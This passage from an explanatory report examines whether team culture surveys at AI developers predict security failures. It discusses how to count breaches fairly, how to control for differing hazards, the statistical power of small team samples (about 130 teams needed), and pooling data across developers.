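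A developer with a trustworthy count could compare its own teams to check whether its culture survey predicts anything. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the differences she found were specific to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than to the hospital as a whole.

The company would first choose failures that a team can cause or prevent, such as starting test runs without the settings check or leaving old credentials active. It would count these for six months, survey the teams, and count again for the following year. It would then check whether adding the survey results to the earlier count predicts the later count better than the earlier count alone. Security staff or outside auditors would do the counting, search every team's records equally thoroughly, and not see the survey results until they had finished. If the teams did the counting, the most open ones could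 easily look worst because they reported more of their failures, as in Edmondson's hospital units.

Teams also face different hazards. A team that runs hacking tests will have more breaches than one that tunes a chatbot's tone, regardless of their cultures. *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (2006) criticises earlier research for rarely controlling for such differences. The company could compare only teams that do similar work, or adjust for the number and type of runs, but either approach uses up some of its limited data.

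Suppose a company has 20 teams with 48 breaches a year between them, an average of 2.4 each, and the teams' true rates vary with a standard deviation of half the average. Even if survey scores matched the true rates perfectly, their correlation with one year's counts would be only about 0.6, because chance accounts for most of the variation in such small counts. If the scores had a more plausible correlation of 0.4 with the true rates, their correlation with the counts would be about 0.24. The company would then have less than a 20% probability of finding a statistically significant result, and would need about 130 teams to raise that to 80%.

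Waiting for more breaches would help only up to a point. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) combined many studies and found that the link between safety climate and later injuries weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, perhaps because workplaces change in the meantime. At an AI developer, a team may have a new manager, new members and a new model within a year. Small teams are also hard to survey, because one new member can shift the average and colleagues may be able to guess who gave which answer.

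Counting test failures is a quicker way to collect data. If outside testers gave every team the same exercises and found an average of ten faults per team, the number of teams needed would fall to about 66. One developer might not have that many teams doing comparable work, but five developers with about 14 each could together provide enough. An auditor would have to use the same survey and exercises at every company, and compare each team only with others at the same company.
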